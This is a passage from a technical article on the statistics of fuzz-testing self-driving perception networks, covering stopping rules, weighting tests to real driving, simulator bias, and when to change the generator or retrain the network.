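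One remedy is to plan the number of checks and divide the 5 per cent among them. With ten planned checks, each gets 0.5 per cent, and the bound after $k$ tests without a find becomes $5.3/k$. Another is a sequential test, which is designed for continuous checking. It compares how likely the results so far would be under an acceptable and an unacceptable failure rate, and continues until the evidence clearly favours one. Its main advantage is that a single event doesn't force a restart, but it rarely shortens testing in the best case. Betschinske and colleagues calculate that, for a 1 per cent risk of passing a bad system, a common version can require less distance than the event-free test only if the developer accepts a more than 92 per cent chance of rejecting a good one.

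### From generated tests to the road

A bound of one in 30,000 applies to tests from this generator, not to images from a car's camera, and the generator's mix of scenes differs from the mix in traffic.

Zhao and colleagues write the failure probability in real use as

$$\theta = \sum_i \theta_i\, Op_i$$

where $Op_i$ is the share of real driving situations that belong to type $i$ and $\theta_i$ is the chance of a failure in a situation of that type. As an illustration, suppose a network fails on one in 100 images with a partly hidden truck and on one in 10,000 others. If 1 per cent of the generated images show such a truck, the campaign's failure rate is about one in 5,000. In a port city where 10 per cent of street scenes show one, the rate is about one in 900. Running more tests from the same generator would only measure the wrong figure more precisely.

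A tester can correct for this with the right weights, but they are hard to obtain and change as traffic and roads change. Betschinske and colleagues likewise find no direct link between a number of test scenarios and a number of kilometres driven. A failing image also doesn't necessarily lead to an accident, because the rest of the driving software may ignore a wrong label that lasts for a single frame.

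Testing by scenario type can still find a particular weakness faster than random driving. Suppose a tester divides the tests equally among 100 types, and a failure mode lies entirely within one of them. If that type makes up 0.1 per cent of real driving, it gets ten times as many tests as it would under random driving. If it makes up 20 per cent, it gets a twentieth as many. Zhao and colleagues use a model of this kind to conclude that neither approach is always better.

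Synthetic tests add an error that more tests can't remove. Zhao and colleagues divide the gap between simulated and real failure estimates into three parts: chance variation in the simulated tests, chance variation in the real ones, and the simulator's own bias. Running more simulated tests reduces only the first. In their worked example, which uses invented figures, 17 of 500 road scenarios end in a near miss, compared with 45 of 2,000 simulated ones. Doubling the simulated tests isn't enough to meet their standard of agreement, so the developer has to improve the simulator. The 2022 generator has this kind of bias because its pasted cars cast no shadows, and generating more tests won't remove it.

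Böhme adds that any statistical guarantee covers only failures that the fuzzer can produce and the tester can recognise. In the 2022 campaign, a network can pass a test despite completely missing a small added pedestrian, so even a million passed tests would put no upper bound on how often that happens.

### Changing the generator or the system

When finding new failures takes too much effort, the tester can change the source data, the mutations, the search or the network instead of stopping. The right choice depends on why new failures have become rare.

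New source photographs help when most tests are duplicates, or when the old collection lacks something the car will meet. Labelling 100 photographs takes 150 hours, at an hour and a half each. The 100 photographs would allow about 89,000 new images for each mutation that adds an object, based on the earlier rough estimate of 890 usable objects per street. Any new vehicles or people in them could also be added to the old streets.

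New mutations need no extra labelling if the generator can update the labels itself, but somebody has to write the mutations and check that the images look real. A short pilot can show whether the effort was worthwhile. If the old generator reveals one new mode per 30,000 tests, another 10,000 tests would reveal two or more only about 4 per cent of the time. Finding two new modes in 10,000 tests of a new mutation is therefore fairly good evidence that it is more productive. Finding none means little, because the old generator would find none about 72 per cent of the time. On NVIDIA SemSeg, this pilot takes roughly 11 hours.

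Guided search suits a generator that can make plenty of new images but wastes most of them on easy cases. *XMutant* (2025) describes a fuzzer that decides what to mutate using explanations of a network's individual predictions, which indicate the parts of an input that mattered most. Instead of raw pixels, it mutates a representation with meaningful parts, such as the points that define the curves of a handwritten digit or the centre line of the road in a driving test. But once earlier results influence later tests, the $3/k$ bound no longer applies without modification, and the estimates from singletons are subject to adaptive bias. A tester can use guided search to find failures and keep a separate set of random tests for the estimates.

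Retraining makes sense when the campaign keeps producing known kinds of failure. Gao, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed using fuzzing to supply additional training data.

After any of these changes, the tester has to restart the counts of singletons and doubletons and the run of tests without a find. A new generator has its own discovery probability, but the tester can keep the list of known modes. Retraining may repair some modes and create others, so that list needs checking too. Running the 884 saved failing images through a retrained NVIDIA SemSeg would take less than an hour and show which old errors remain. It wouldn't show how the network does on new images, especially if the developer used the saved ones for training. Any run of 90,000 tests without a find applies only to the old network, so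 the developer needs fresh tests to establish the bound for the retrained one.
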